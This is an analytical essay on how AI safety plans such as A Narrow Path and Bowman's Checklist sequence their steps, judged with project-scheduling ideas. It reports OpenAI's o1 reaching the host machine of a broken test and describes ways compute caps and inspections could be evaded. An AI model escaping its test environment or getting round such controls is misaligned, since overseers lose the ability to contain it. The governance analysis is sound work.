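# How published AI safety plans order their steps, and whether the order is justified

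## What a dependency claim is and how to test one

An AI safety plan is a set of proposed actions for getting through the development of advanced AI without a catastrophe. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, asks that such a plan answer "who does what, when, how and why?" Several authors have answered the "when" by dividing the work into ordered groups of steps, called phases. In doing so, they claim that some steps have to wait for others. They argue for some of these claims and leave others implied by the numbering of the phases.

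The plans share a small vocabulary. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. Transformative AI (TAI) need not meet that standard, but it could change the economy and research on the scale of an industrial revolution. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, and much of the worry behind these plans is that someone will build a superintelligence before anybody knows how to align it. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. The most capable systems need enormous amounts of compute, and the chips and data centres that supply it can be found by inspectors. Some authors therefore propose training thresholds, which are rules that apply to any training run above a stated number of FLOP. Verification means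 checking that another party is keeping an agreement, for example that a rival country has no secret training run above the threshold.

Six plans set out an order in enough detail to examine. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) is a programme for policymakers that begins with prohibition. *The Checklist* (2024), posted a month earlier by Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety group at the AI company Anthropic, gives his own view of what Anthropic or a similarly placed developer has to accomplish. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement for a halt, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, for people who work on AI governance and policy. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*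 (2025) describes steps for governments to take towards an International AI Agency. *AI 2040: Plan A* depends on a deal between the United States and China. The sixth plan is a four-phase roadmap for a leading AI company with little time to spare, condensed in the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*.

### What "A before B" can mean

A dependency claim is a statement that one step of a plan cannot, or should not, begin or finish before another is done. The earlier step, A, is the prerequisite of the later step, B.

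Project managers have long known that "A must come before B" can mean several things. NASA's *Schedule Management Handbook* (2020) distinguishes four kinds of link between tasks. In a finish-to-start link, B cannot start until A has finished, as when a house cannot be roofed until its framing is complete. In a finish-to-finish link, B can start at any time but cannot finish until A has finished. In a start-to-start link, B cannot start until A has started. In a start-to-finish link, which is rare, B cannot finish until A has started. NASA recommends finish-to-start links wherever they fit, because they show most accurately how much slack a schedule has.

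A plan in numbered phases uses finish-to-start links by default, meaning that each phase must finish before the next can start. This is a strong claim. Diplomats may well need working verification technology before they sign a treaty, but they do not necessarily need it before they first meet.

Dependencies also differ in how strict they are. *Activity Sequencing*, a chapter of the Project Management Institute's guide to the profession, separates mandatory dependencies, which are "inherent in the nature of the work being done", from discretionary ones, which the project team defines. A building needs its foundation before its superstructure, so that dependency is mandatory, or "hard logic". Discretionary dependencies, or "soft logic", reflect best practice in a field or a preference for one sequence when others would also work. The chapter also describes external dependencies, such as the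 environmental hearings that a construction firm may have to go through before it can prepare a site.

These classes are a little coarse for AI policy, so it helps to sort dependency claims by the reason an author has, or might have, for putting one step before another.

A dependency claim may mean that step B is impossible without step A. For example, no inspector can check a limit on training compute that nobody has defined. This kind of claim is the easiest to test, since one counterexample refutes it. If it is true, the order needs no enforcement, because nobody can do B before A.

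Much more often, B is possible without A but dangerous. For example, no physical law prevents a company from training a superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment. To justify the order, the author must compare the harm of going ahead without A with the harm of waiting for it. The author must also consider people who don't accept the warning, because it won't restrain them. Such a plan therefore tends to need a further step to hold back those who would go ahead anyway.

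Some steps are politically impossible until something else has happened. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, so something has to create it first. Such claims are forecasts about how people will behave. A single accident or election can make a step easier or harder to achieve than forecast, so these claims are a weak basis for a fixed sequence.

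A and B may also compete for the same people or money. Schedulers easily overlook this because, as NASA notes, the usual method of finding the longest chain of tasks doesn't account for resources. If one team of engineers has to build both the safety tests and the monitoring tools, it can't do all the work at once, but that limit alone doesn't determine which job goes first. Adding a second team would remove the dependency.

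Finally, the author may simply prefer the order. During 2024, ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, revised its programme on AI with safety guarantees. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) says that ARIA originally planned to invite proposals on applications last. After feedback, it moved that call to second, directly after the first call on theory, so that people with real uses in mind could shape the requirements early. The original order was a choice that ARIA could reverse within months. *Activity Sequencing* advises teams to document such choices fully, because they can limit later scheduling options.

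Several of these reasons can apply to the same pair of steps. Governments can sign a treaty without a way to verify compliance, but they may find it dangerous to rely on, and their legislatures may refuse to ratify it. An author who writes only that verification "comes first" could mean any of these things, and each requires different evidence.

### Working backwards from the goal

People who design social programmes find prerequisites by working backward from the outcome they want. They ask what must be true for it to come about, then ask the same of each answer until they reach something they can do now. Richard Elmore's *Backward mapping* (1979) used that name for the method, which is now the core of what charities and funders call a theory of change. In *Theory of Change Basics*, Taplin and Clark (2012) want planners to write down why each outcome is needed to achieve the next. Their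 quality review also checks whether the outcomes are in the right order and whether the preconditions are "actually preconditions".

They also separate preconditions from assumptions. Both are necessary for success, but an assumption is a condition that already holds and that planners expect to continue. In their example, a programme to raise employment has to bring decent jobs to an area, which is a precondition, while its planners assume that the buses to those jobs will keep running. If the buses stop, the programme fails even though its staff have completed every step on the chart. Similarly, a limit on training compute depends on the assumption that dangerous systems will continue to need a great deal of compute.

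Numbered phases make it easy to mistake preconditions of a goal for preconditions of one another. *Backwards Mapping and Connecting Outcomes*, from the same tradition, describes Project Superwomen, a programme meant to get women into lasting employment at a livable wage. Its designers identified three preconditions: coping skills, marketable skills and appropriate workplace behaviour. Although each is a precondition of the job, that does not make any of them a precondition of another, and a programme could teach all three in the same month. Likewise, a good outcome from advanced AI may require both a treaty and a science of alignment, but that alone is no reason to finish one before starting the other.

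### What a wrong order costs

Whether steps depend on each other affects how long a plan takes. Suppose that in a hypothetical plan, technical standards for measuring AI training take 12 months, verification technology takes 18, and a treaty takes 24. The plan takes 54 months if each step must wait for the previous one to finish, but 24 months if all three can start at once.

Now suppose that only some of the work has to wait. The engineers cannot start until they have the standards, because the standards determine what their devices should measure. The negotiators can do their first 18 months of work by themselves, but they need the finished technology for the last six, when they write the inspection terms. The plan then takes 12 + 18 + 6 = 36 months.

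| Arrangement (invented figures) | Standards done | Verification technology done | Treaty done |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in series | month 12 | month 30 | month 54 |
| All in parallel | month 12 | month 18 | month 24 |
| Linked only where one step needs another | month 12 | month 30 | month 36 |

A false dependency makes a plan take longer than it needs to. If the three steps are independent, running them in series adds 30 months. If the links are as in the last row, it adds 18 months, entirely because the planner delayed the start of negotiations when only their completion had to wait. If a dangerous AI system arrives in month 40, the plan in series fails, while the linked plan will have finished four months earlier. Worries about time have led some researchers to avoid long sequences. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a technical research agenda, treats powerful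 AI by 2030 as plausible and so aims to be "anytime", with safety measures that developers could put in place quickly whenever they need them.

A false dependency does not always delay a programme. The chain of steps that takes longest is called the critical path, and it determines the earliest date on which a programme can finish, as explained in *Ten Best Practices* from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In the linked schedule, the critical path runs through the standards, the technology and the last six months of the treaty. The negotiators' first 18 months are not on that path and have a year of slack. A rule that diplomats may not meet until the standards are ready would have no justification, but it would not delay the programme, because they would begin in month 12 and finish their preliminaries in month 30, when the technology arrived.

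Discovering a missed dependency is worse. Suppose the planners think the three steps are independent and start them all at once. When the standards come out in month 12, the engineers learn that they have wasted a year measuring the wrong quantity. They start again and finish in month 30, just as they would have if they had waited for the standards. The governments have already signed the treaty in month 24, with inspection terms written for the abandoned design, and they need six months after month 30 to rewrite those terms. The treaty therefore becomes checkable in month 36, the same month as under the properly linked plan. But for the twelve months after signing, the parties have accepted limits that nobody can check, and a country that cheats can gain a year on one that complies.

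The planners would probably not have foreseen this. GAO's *Best Practice 2* warns that when a schedule lacks the right links, an early slip does not move the dates of the tasks that depend on it. The chart would therefore have kept showing a finish in month 24. Project managers sometimes overlap steps on purpose, which they call fast tracking. Patrick Weaver, a scheduling consultant quoted in PMI's *On the right track*, says that this almost always raises risk and may cause rework that reduces the time saved.

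Whether it is worse to act too early or to wait unnecessarily depends on how soon the danger comes and whether anyone can undo the premature step. Engineers can rebuild a measuring device, but nobody has a method for recalling a misaligned superintelligence, so a few wasted months are a small loss before a step that could create one. Waiting is usually the worse mistake for a meeting of diplomats or a draft standard.

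### Five questions to ask

The dependencies that deserve scrutiny are therefore those on the critical path and those whose neglect would do lasting harm. Five questions test them:

1. Is a reason given?
2. Could B start without A?
3. Would that be worse than waiting?
4. Does A itself need B?
5. What would show that A is finished?

If A also needs B, the plan contains a circular dependency: each step needs the other to be done first. The plan's author then has to find a partial version of one step that can be done without the other. Answering the question about finishing requires an exit condition, an observable state that lets one phase end and the next begin. By Taplin and Clark's demanding standard, an indicator should specify how many of whom or what will reach which level, and by when. An exit condition such as "alignment is solved" falls far short of this.

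A small case from AI regulation has answers to all five questions. Watermarking embeds a signal in AI-generated text, images, audio or video so that software can recognise it later. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) argues that standards bodies must act before regulators can enforce a watermarking rule, because enforceable mandates require shared benchmarks, which in turn require initial research and coordination on standards. The paper allows a year for this groundwork and two to four years for enforcement in high-risk fields and mutual recognition between countries.

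The mandates have, in a sense, already started without the benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act and a California statute both call for durable marking so far as it is technically feasible, but neither specifies how much editing a mark must survive. Nemecek and colleagues do not consider this a mistake, since laws often leave the numbers to later rules. The US Clean Air Act, for instance, directs an agency to set pollutant levels instead of setting them itself. Nemecek and colleagues insist that technical requirements, audits and enforcement are not sequential stages. Their "one hard dependency" is that a rule cannot refer to a benchmark that does not exist, so a statute can be passed before the benchmark is ready, but the numerical threshold has to wait.

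In their tests, Google's text watermark was detectable in 86.6% of marked samples before editing and in 6.4% after software had paraphrased them, at a setting that wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked texts. Meta's image watermark survived ordinary JPEG compression every time. Without a common threshold, a company can adopt the weaker kind and claim to comply. This is a good reason to develop the benchmarks quickly, but a weaker reason to delay the law, because the standards also depend partly on the law. In Europe, the Commission, acting under the AI Act, asks the standards organisations to write them. But a standards body can act before any legislature does, by provisionally adopting the academic benchmarks that already exist for text, images and audio.

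Nemecek and colleagues propose judging whether the prerequisite is finished by a named test suite for each medium and a pass mark. After routine edits, detectors must still catch at least 90% of marked content and wrongly flag no more than 1% of unmarked content. Anyone can look up whether such a suite exists. The research community has not yet produced one for video, so Nemecek and colleagues instead use the test protocol that came with one of Meta's watermarks.

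## A Narrow Path: prohibition, then stability, then science

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. Miotti and colleagues wrote it because they had found no other plan that tried to deal with the whole risk of extinction from AI. They divide the work into three phases, numbered from zero:

- Phase 0, Safety: countries immediately adopt laws and set up regulators that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.
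- Phase 1, Stability: countries build international institutions, so that rivalry between states or a rogue developer does not undo those controls.
- Phase 2, Flourishing: scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence, and engineers use that knowledge to build transformative AI under human control.

None of the phases ends in superintelligence. The AI in Phase 2 could automate a lot of work, but it is meant to remain a tool.

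### Why prohibition comes first

Andrea Miotti, who founded and directs ControlAI, explained the order later that month in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He expected superintelligence within roughly three to 15 years, and he believes it would by default cause human extinction because nobody knows how to control it. Three years is probably too short for governments to build new institutions or for scientists to found a new science, so the prohibition is meant to give them more time. It comes first because of the danger. Governments could start with the science and leave companies alone, but Miotti thinks humanity would probably not survive long enough to use the results.

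A Narrow Path puts stability next, in Phase 1, because of competition between countries. A country that has limited its own AI will start to ask why it should hold back while others rush ahead, and its safety rules will erode. Miotti adds that delay makes control more intrusive. Inspectors can monitor large data centres without looking into anybody's home, but once dangerous systems have spread to every household, only mass surveillance could contain them.

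Miotti's case for putting science last is less complete. The interviewer, Gus Docker, objected that engineers have often built first and found the theory later, as with the steam engine. Miotti replied that people can learn from one exploding factory or one plane crash, whereas a technology that endangers everyone may allow no second attempt. That is a good reason to finish the science before building very powerful AI, but it doesn't justify delaying the science until the institutions are finished. Miotti doesn't want that delay either, since he urges governments to begin work on measurement now. Phase 2 therefore contains two steps with different prerequisites. The science could begin on the first day of Phase 0, while building transformative AI has to wait for the science and, if Miotti is right about competition, for the institutions too.

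The 20-year figure also implies that Phase 0 has to start first and stay in force after Phase 1 begins. When Docker asked why not five years or 50, Miotti called the number "a forcing function". It made the authors check whether all their measures together would really hold off superintelligence for that long, when they might otherwise have settled for a feeling that each would help a little. He chose 20 because governments are slow and people underestimate how long things take. He thinks that, with great effort, countries could set up the institutions, coordinate globally and lay the scientific foundations in less time than that. All this work has to happen while the prohibition is in force.

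However, a date is a poor condition for ending the ban, because the science might still be unfinished in year 20. Docker suggested that the ban should in principle last until the problem is solved, with 20 years as a figure for people to rally around, and Miotti agreed. On that view, the ban would end once the science of intelligence is mature enough, but Miotti gave no test for that.

The case for putting prohibition first also depends on the danger being near. If superintelligence were a century away, doing the research first would be much less risky. A Narrow Path argues for urgency in its opening pages, but the sources there are uneven. In the comments under the announcement by Miotti and colleagues, a reader checked the introduction's factual claims and judged about half of them accurate. For the claim that recent history shows people can create AI to rival humanity, the footnote led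 to a March 2023 magazine article whose author had given ChatGPT an IQ test. Another claim relied on "reasonable" estimates without naming any.

The reader accepted the claim that developers treat superintelligence as a matter of "when" and not "if". Another commenter did not, because the cited texts use phrases such as "could arrive", and one is an Anthropic employee's personal essay, not a company statement. Most of the footnotes for the claim that leading scientists, executives and politicians acknowledge the risk supported it, but one, a report by a firm called Gladstone, fell well short of showing that the US government recognises the danger. The reader thought the badly sourced claims could well be true. The check covered only the introduction, so its findings are not evidence against the policies.

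### The four conditions of Phase 0

Phase 0 has four conditions. The first three prohibit building AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of their environment, and "unbounded" AIs, whose abilities the developer cannot predict. The fourth limits how generally intelligent an AI may become, and regulators enforce it through licences.

Miotti wants to ban self-improvement and break-out because either ability would let a system escape every other limit. As an early case of break-out, he cites OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. The testers gave o1 a computer-security challenge that was broken by mistake. The model gained access to the machine hosting the test, started a fresh environment there and solved the challenge in it. It never left the server, and Miotti grants that people dispute whether this counts as breaking out. He wants outside inspectors to settle such disputes so that companies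 do not judge themselves.

The ban on unbounded AI is modeled on engineering, where the builder of a bridge can calculate in advance how many cars it will carry. Miotti wants AI developers to state before deployment what a system will and will not be able to do. This is easy for a program that only looks for cancer in scans, and fairly easy for AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. For a general system, a developer might rule out chemistry skills by showing that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not learned any indirectly. Miotti believes that developers could in principle bound general systems, but concedes that nobody has.

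A Narrow Path would require licences for models above a certain size, and a developer would have to make a convincing case that a system is safe before deploying it. Cloud providers would have to know who their customers are and be able to shut a model down. National regulators, independent of politicians, could stop training runs, revoke licences permanently and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. One commenter worried that a provider would hesitate to use an expensive kill switch on its own customers, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue over needless shutdowns. The commenter then noticed that the plan also includes controls built into the chips, which might do this job later.

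Besides limiting single training runs, Miotti and his co-authors would cap the total computing power of each data centre. The cap creates what arms-control specialists call a breakout time, meaning the time a cheat needs to get from legal activity to a forbidden result. The calculation is a single division:

breakout time = compute needed for the forbidden system ÷ computing speed of the data centre

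Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous system needs 10^27 FLOP to train and the law caps a data centre at 10^19 FLOP per second. An illegal training run would then take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years. Someone who smuggled in enough chips to double the speed would still need 19 months, which gives inspectors a fair chance of noticing. But if somebody found a training method that needed only a tenth of the compute, the run would take less than four months at the legal speed. Another commenter on the plan considered this its main weakness, because monitoring large data centres does little to stop people from improving algorithms.

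### The dispute over AIs improving AIs

Better algorithms would weaken the cap, and AI systems that do research could find them faster than people can, so the ban on AIs improving AIs also helps protect the cap. Of the four conditions, however, this ban met the most resistance. A commenter argued that it adds little protection beyond the other three and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The commenter preferred a cheaper plan with more policies that react to dangers as they appear.

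Miotti and colleagues answered that they had narrowed the rule to "found systems". Developers find these systems through mathematical optimisation, adjusting billions of numbers until the program performs well, instead of writing them line by line. The rule forbids using one found system to improve another, but people may still improve AI themselves or use handwritten code to improve other handwritten code. It would not cover most ordinary software. The next person to reply in the thread pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system are found systems too.

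The definition spares most of the software industry, but the remaining burden falls on the AI developers, who have the most to gain from breaking the rule. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they were using their current models to speed up the engineers working on the next ones. He wants to stop GPT-4 from helping "considerably" with GPT-5, but he would let an AI transcribe a meeting about GPT-5 and let Nvidia design chips with AI. When Docker asked about an OpenAI researcher who has a language model write code and then uses the code to improve OpenAI's systems, Miotti called it an interesting case on a spectrum and left the edge cases to the courts. Writing code is a large part of AI research, so most of the cases that come up under the rule may be like this one.

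The objection that the rule is too unpopular is now weaker. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. A planned bill may never become law, but it shows that an elected politician is willing to defend the idea. Khanna's ban also differs from Phase 0 in that it would end when a stated condition is met, rather than after a set number of years.

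### The commission and the joint laboratory

Phase 1 adds two international bodies. The International AI Safety Commission resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would track stocks of computing power, check that each country has a licensing system and enforces the safety conditions, and help countries monitor one another. The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) is a joint laboratory. Its staff would work under security like that of a national defence programme and could do more advanced work than private companies may. Member countries would share the results once GUARD had shown them to be safe.

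GUARD is meant to make the prohibition easier to accept. It gives countries that might otherwise build powerful AI alone a shared way to pursue their ambitions, and it gives poorer countries a reason to join. It should also prevent one company or state from keeping all the gains. One commenter wanted GUARD to sell shares and subscriptions as companies do, which might win over the industry.

Docker imagined Nigeria deciding whether to join GUARD and doubted that it would ever receive the benefits, given that most advances in AI can also serve as weapons. Miotti answered that GUARD could release some results only to member governments, and only results that it had proved safe. These limits make GUARD safer but reduce the incentive to join. They also create a problem of order, because the methods for proving that a powerful general system is safe belong to Phase 2. Until those methods exist,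 GUARD can share narrow tools like AlphaFold, which may be enough at first, but the larger benefits have to wait.

Miotti thinks countries can reach an agreement before monitoring technology improves. Political agreement should come first, in his view, because inspectors need a legal basis to use any device, and he expects major governments to find a way to check compliance once they decide to act. Inspectors could begin by visiting big data centres in person, since these use a lot of energy and are hard to hide. Chips that report whether a training run has a valid licence could follow, though they existed only as prototypes in 2024. Anyone who cheated by spreading a run over a hundred small sites would lose much of the computing power to the slow connections between them, and Miotti would rely on sanctions to address the remaining risk.

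Putting agreement before new technology works better for some of the Phase 0 rules than for others. It can work for the cap on the size of data centres, because an inspector with a list of serial numbers can check compliance. But counting chips won't reveal whether engineers are using one model to improve another, so under the ban on AIs improving AIs, countries would have to rely on each other's word or on inspectors with access to the companies' staff and records.

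### Limiting an intelligence that nobody can measure

The fourth condition of Phase 0 limits general intelligence, but the science of measuring intelligence comes in Phase 2. Miotti and colleagues admit in their introduction that nobody can currently predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be. The plan is circular if regulators need a measure of intelligence to set the limit and scientists need the limit to survive long enough to find that measure.

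Miotti proposes starting with a rough proxy for capability, and the best one he knows is compute. Developers have found that more compute produces more capable systems, even if they can't say which abilities will appear at which point. Compute also suits regulators. *Beyond the Threshold*, an essay on compute governance, argues for hardware rules on the grounds that whether a training run used 10^26 FLOP is a factual question, whereas limits on capability depend on contested benchmarks.

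The substitute has known faults. Miotti mentions the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a revised training recipe that brought large gains without extra compute, and o1, which owes part of its ability to the compute it uses while answering, which a limit on training does not capture. As a fail-safe, he proposes that examiners give AI systems the same jobs as remote workers. A system that outperforms those workers would count as having crossed the compute threshold, however little compute went into it. He uses human workers as the benchmark because humans can build AI, so a machine that matches them in all areas could presumably do so too, and faster.

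He compares the effort to the history of measuring temperature. People first put one hand in cold water and the other in hot and noted the difference, and they developed thermometers much later. Governments could likewise start with crude comparisons between AIs and workers and improve the tests as they learn.

This removes the circularity for the licensing rules, because a regulator can enforce a crude limit without a theory of intelligence. Some of the danger remains, though. A regulator can apply the compute limit before training starts, but examiners can compare a system with remote workers only once it exists, so an unexpectedly efficient method could produce a dangerous system before anyone has tested it. A wide safety margin in the compute limit would reduce this risk but would also block some harmless systems.

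The circle is harder to break for the rule on unbounded AI, which requires developers to show in advance what a general system cannot do. Miotti looks to Phase 2 for the tools to do this: precise specifications of forbidden behaviour, and mathematical proofs that at least the core parts of a system obey them. Programmers have proved such things about some military and nuclear software, and he hopes that narrow AI will help to extend the method. Until then, a regulator would have to either refuse most general-purpose systems or accept weaker evidence than the rule seems to require. Miotti says that ControlAI does not oppose AI development in general and that the 20 years would still bring massive automation, but the rule, read strictly, would prevent much of that automation.

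### Holding states to Phase 0 before Phase 1 exists

Phase 0 is meant to stop anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence. National laws can do that only if every country capable of building it adopts and keeps them, but the institutions meant to make countries comply don't arrive until Phase 1. In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research events, held one for "red-teaming" *A Narrow Path*, in which participants looked for ways the plan could fail. A reviewer of one entry, Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems*, pointed to the lack of incentives to join the treaty system as Phase 0 describes it.

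Another participant examined how the plan would fare in China and found four assumptions that may not hold there.

The plan assumes independent regulators. The participant argued that regulators in China are under pressure from the central government, local governments and businesses, and that small concessions could add up until a company is close to superintelligence and the regulator is either unaware or complicit. Regulators there can still be competent and transparent, even if independence may not be achievable. The participant's model is China's civil nuclear industry, in which national bodies answer to ministries led by the Communist Party and the IAEA still carries out inspections.

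A Narrow Path also assumes that national rules are enforced locally. In China, local officials do much of the enforcement, and their careers depend on growth and investment. During the clean-air campaign of 2013–2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air-quality monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams. A treaty could insist on central supervision. It could also provide local authorities with equipment and training, which would also let the international body see what they are doing.

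A Narrow Path also assumes that companies will police themselves and that compute limits will catch those that don't. A laboratory might train several models, each below the threshold, on grey-market chips and merge them after the audit. Chinese models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had already nearly matched the performance of much larger Western models with far less training compute. The participant suggested regular logs of a model's state during training, checks that the logs match the declared run, and security features in the chips. Party officials already working inside technology companies could help if they took safety seriously.

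Finally, the plan assumes that a government which signs will keep wanting to comply. China still struggles to make the most advanced chips in quantity, so it has reason to protect its access to foreign ones. As it becomes self-sufficient, it will lose less by leaving the treaty. The United States, which leads, may also see little reason to sign an agreement that lets China catch up. The participant objects to the plan's order because it addresses defection by states only in Phase 1, "after the treaty system is in place". The remedy is to settle the incentives at the outset. States that leave would face sanctions, while members would get access to chips, prominent roles in GUARD, the use of safety-tested models and an early promise to share the profits of any safe and highly capable AI.

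Of these four points, only the last concerns the sequence of phases. The others would trouble a Chinese regulator whatever the order, and similar problems can arise in other countries. The complaint about sequence is fair but easy to address. Governments can start both phases together, negotiating the penalties and rewards of Phase 1 while they draft the laws of Phase 0. Even so, time is limited. If access to foreign chips is one of the main rewards, it is worth most to China now and less each year, so a plan that leaves incentives for later will have less to offer.

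### National laws before a treaty

ControlAI later turned the proposals into a campaign with *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which has two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and persuade them to take a position. The policies for individual countries largely follow Phase 0. They include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, bans on dangerous abilities such as automated AI research and hacking, a requirement that companies prove, before running a system, that it won't use forbidden abilities, and licences for advanced development.

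ControlAI explicitly puts national laws before a treaty. It says countries must eventually agree on international rules, which requires some of them to adopt the measures "domestically first" and then build consensus and pressure for a treaty. This political reasoning has some merit. A government that already restricts its own companies is more credible when it asks others to do the same, and each law that passes gives the next country a model.

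But governments don't strictly need a national law before they can negotiate a treaty, and they have a reason to negotiate first. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), a later ControlAI plan, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour acknowledge that a prohibition means giving up economic and military advantages. Lawmakers who are asked to do so alone may well prefer to wait for a treaty that binds their rivals, but if the treaty depends on national laws, their waiting delays it. A legislature could avoid this deadlock by passing a law that takes effect only when certain other countries have passed the same one.

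ControlAI's later work is less strict about the sequence. In the budget plan, ControlAI reasons backwards from an international ban to a powerful first coalition of countries, and then to public awareness, which it calls the bottleneck. The documents it wants to draft include national bills that carry out a country's duties under an international agreement, so in that case the agreement comes first. In its campaign statement in Canada, ControlAI asks the government to treat protection from superintelligence as a national security priority, including by negotiating an international "trust but verify" regime. Its report on its work in 2025 describes awareness as the necessary first step and lists national laws and international agreements side by side as the next.

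Under the budget plan, if China stays out, the coalition would have to be strong enough to deter China and any rogue developers from building superintelligence. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour put their chance of achieving a ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million, and they say these numbers come mostly from gut feeling.

Awareness is the prerequisite that ControlAI can measure best. It reports more than 110 supporters among British lawmakers, with one in two signing up after a briefing. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. However, the British statement asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and does not mention a ban, so a signature shows that a lawmaker takes the risk seriously, but not that they would vote for Phase 0.

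Some legislators have gone further. Eleven British MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment that would require a minister to report on possible causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligence. The House of Commons had not yet considered it when *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* appeared. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Their bill would pause advanced AI, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

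The same month, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The British government has so far declined, replying that this was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

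## Bowman's safety checklist for an AI developer

Sam Bowman wrote *The Checklist* for a world in which governments don't forbid companies from building superintelligence, as ControlAI wants them to. He assumes that companies will probably build transformative AI this decade, in a political and business climate much like today's, and asks what Anthropic or a similar company would have to do for that to go well. The plan does not commit Anthropic to anything, and he expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* nevertheless lists it as part of Anthropic's public agenda for alignment.

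Bowman defines TAI more strictly than usual, as AI that could replace a person in any job people can do remotely, including AI research. He thinks such systems could speed up research so much that substantially superhuman ones follow within a few months or years.

### Chapters that end whether or not the work is done

The plan has three chapters:

- Chapter 1, preparation: the company's best models are not yet TAI.
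- Chapter 2, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework": the best models qualify as TAI but are not dramatically superhuman in most fields. They greatly speed up research, including safety research, and people can still roughly follow what they do.
- Chapter 3, life after TAI: the best models are broadly superhuman and act in ways that people struggle to understand, at a pace nobody can match.

Bowman links the chapters to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that matches safeguards to each model's dangers. In 2024 the policy used numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Chapter 1 runs up to early ASL-4, Chapter 2 belongs to ASL-4, and Chapter 3 requires the extreme precautions of ASL-5.

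Bowman's chapters end when models reach a new level of ability, whereas the phases in *A Narrow Path* end when governments have built something. A chapter can therefore end with its tasks unfinished, and Bowman expects this to happen to many of the Chapter 1 tasks. Chapter 2 may also end abruptly if AI-assisted research starts to accelerate itself. His dependency claims are therefore deadlines, of the form "finish A before the models can do B". The chapters don't hold the models back. Bowman relies on the scaling policy to do that, since Anthropic would pause under it if its safeguards were not ready.

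### Which goals have to come first

Bowman puts most of the goals in Chapter 1. He does not say which of these Chapter 2 depends on and which merely fall in the same period, but readers can work this out from the reasons he gives.

| Chapter 1 goal | Does Chapter 2 depend on it? |
|---|---|
| Stay close to the frontier of capabilities | Yes, if this company is to take part in Chapter 2 |
| Largely solve alignment training for early TAI | Yes, because nobody could otherwise rely on its research |
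| Build safeguards that hold even if the AI tries to do harm | Yes, because alignment training will be imperfect |
| Protect model weights to the ASL-3 and ASL-4 standards | Yes, because a thief could disable the safeguards |
| Prepare safety cases for ASL-4 models, using interpretability, evidence of robustness and new basic science | Yes, though some of the methods can replace one another |
| Build evaluations for ASL-4 and ASL-5 | Yes for ASL-4; Bowman wants the ASL-5 tests ready once models reach ASL-4 |
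| Write a well-calibrated scaling policy | Yes, if the company is to hold itself to the other goals |
| Prepare to pause or withdraw models | Yes, in case the other goals are late |
| Have a second team stress-test the safety cases | Not strictly, since the first team could get them right |
| Have independent people judge the safety cases | Not technically, but outsiders have little reason to trust the result otherwise |
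| Protect algorithmic secrets | Probably not; this is partly practice for Chapter 2 |
| Help society become more resilient | No, but it limits the damage if safeguards fail |
| Forecast dangers and the readiness of safeguards | No, but it improves the planning |
| Build adaptable research infrastructure | No, but it lets the company use AI help sooner |
| Produce clear demonstrations of emerging risks | No; this can happen whenever evidence appears |
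| Lay the groundwork for AI welfare | No; it prepares for welfare decisions in Chapter 2 |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A safety case is a report giving evidence that a system is safe in stated circumstances. Bowman hopes that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, will supply some of the best evidence. If it falls short, the developer will have to rely more on experts attacking the safeguards and on automated tests, so interpretability is not a prerequisite for a safety case.

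The company must finish two of Chapter 2's six goals before Chapter 3. It must protect its weights against the most advanced state attackers and know how to align a substantially superhuman AI. Bowman wants the core problems of alignment "fully, perfectly solved" by then, or else a related problem such as corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. His stated reason is that a misaligned system of that strength could quickly undo every other protection.

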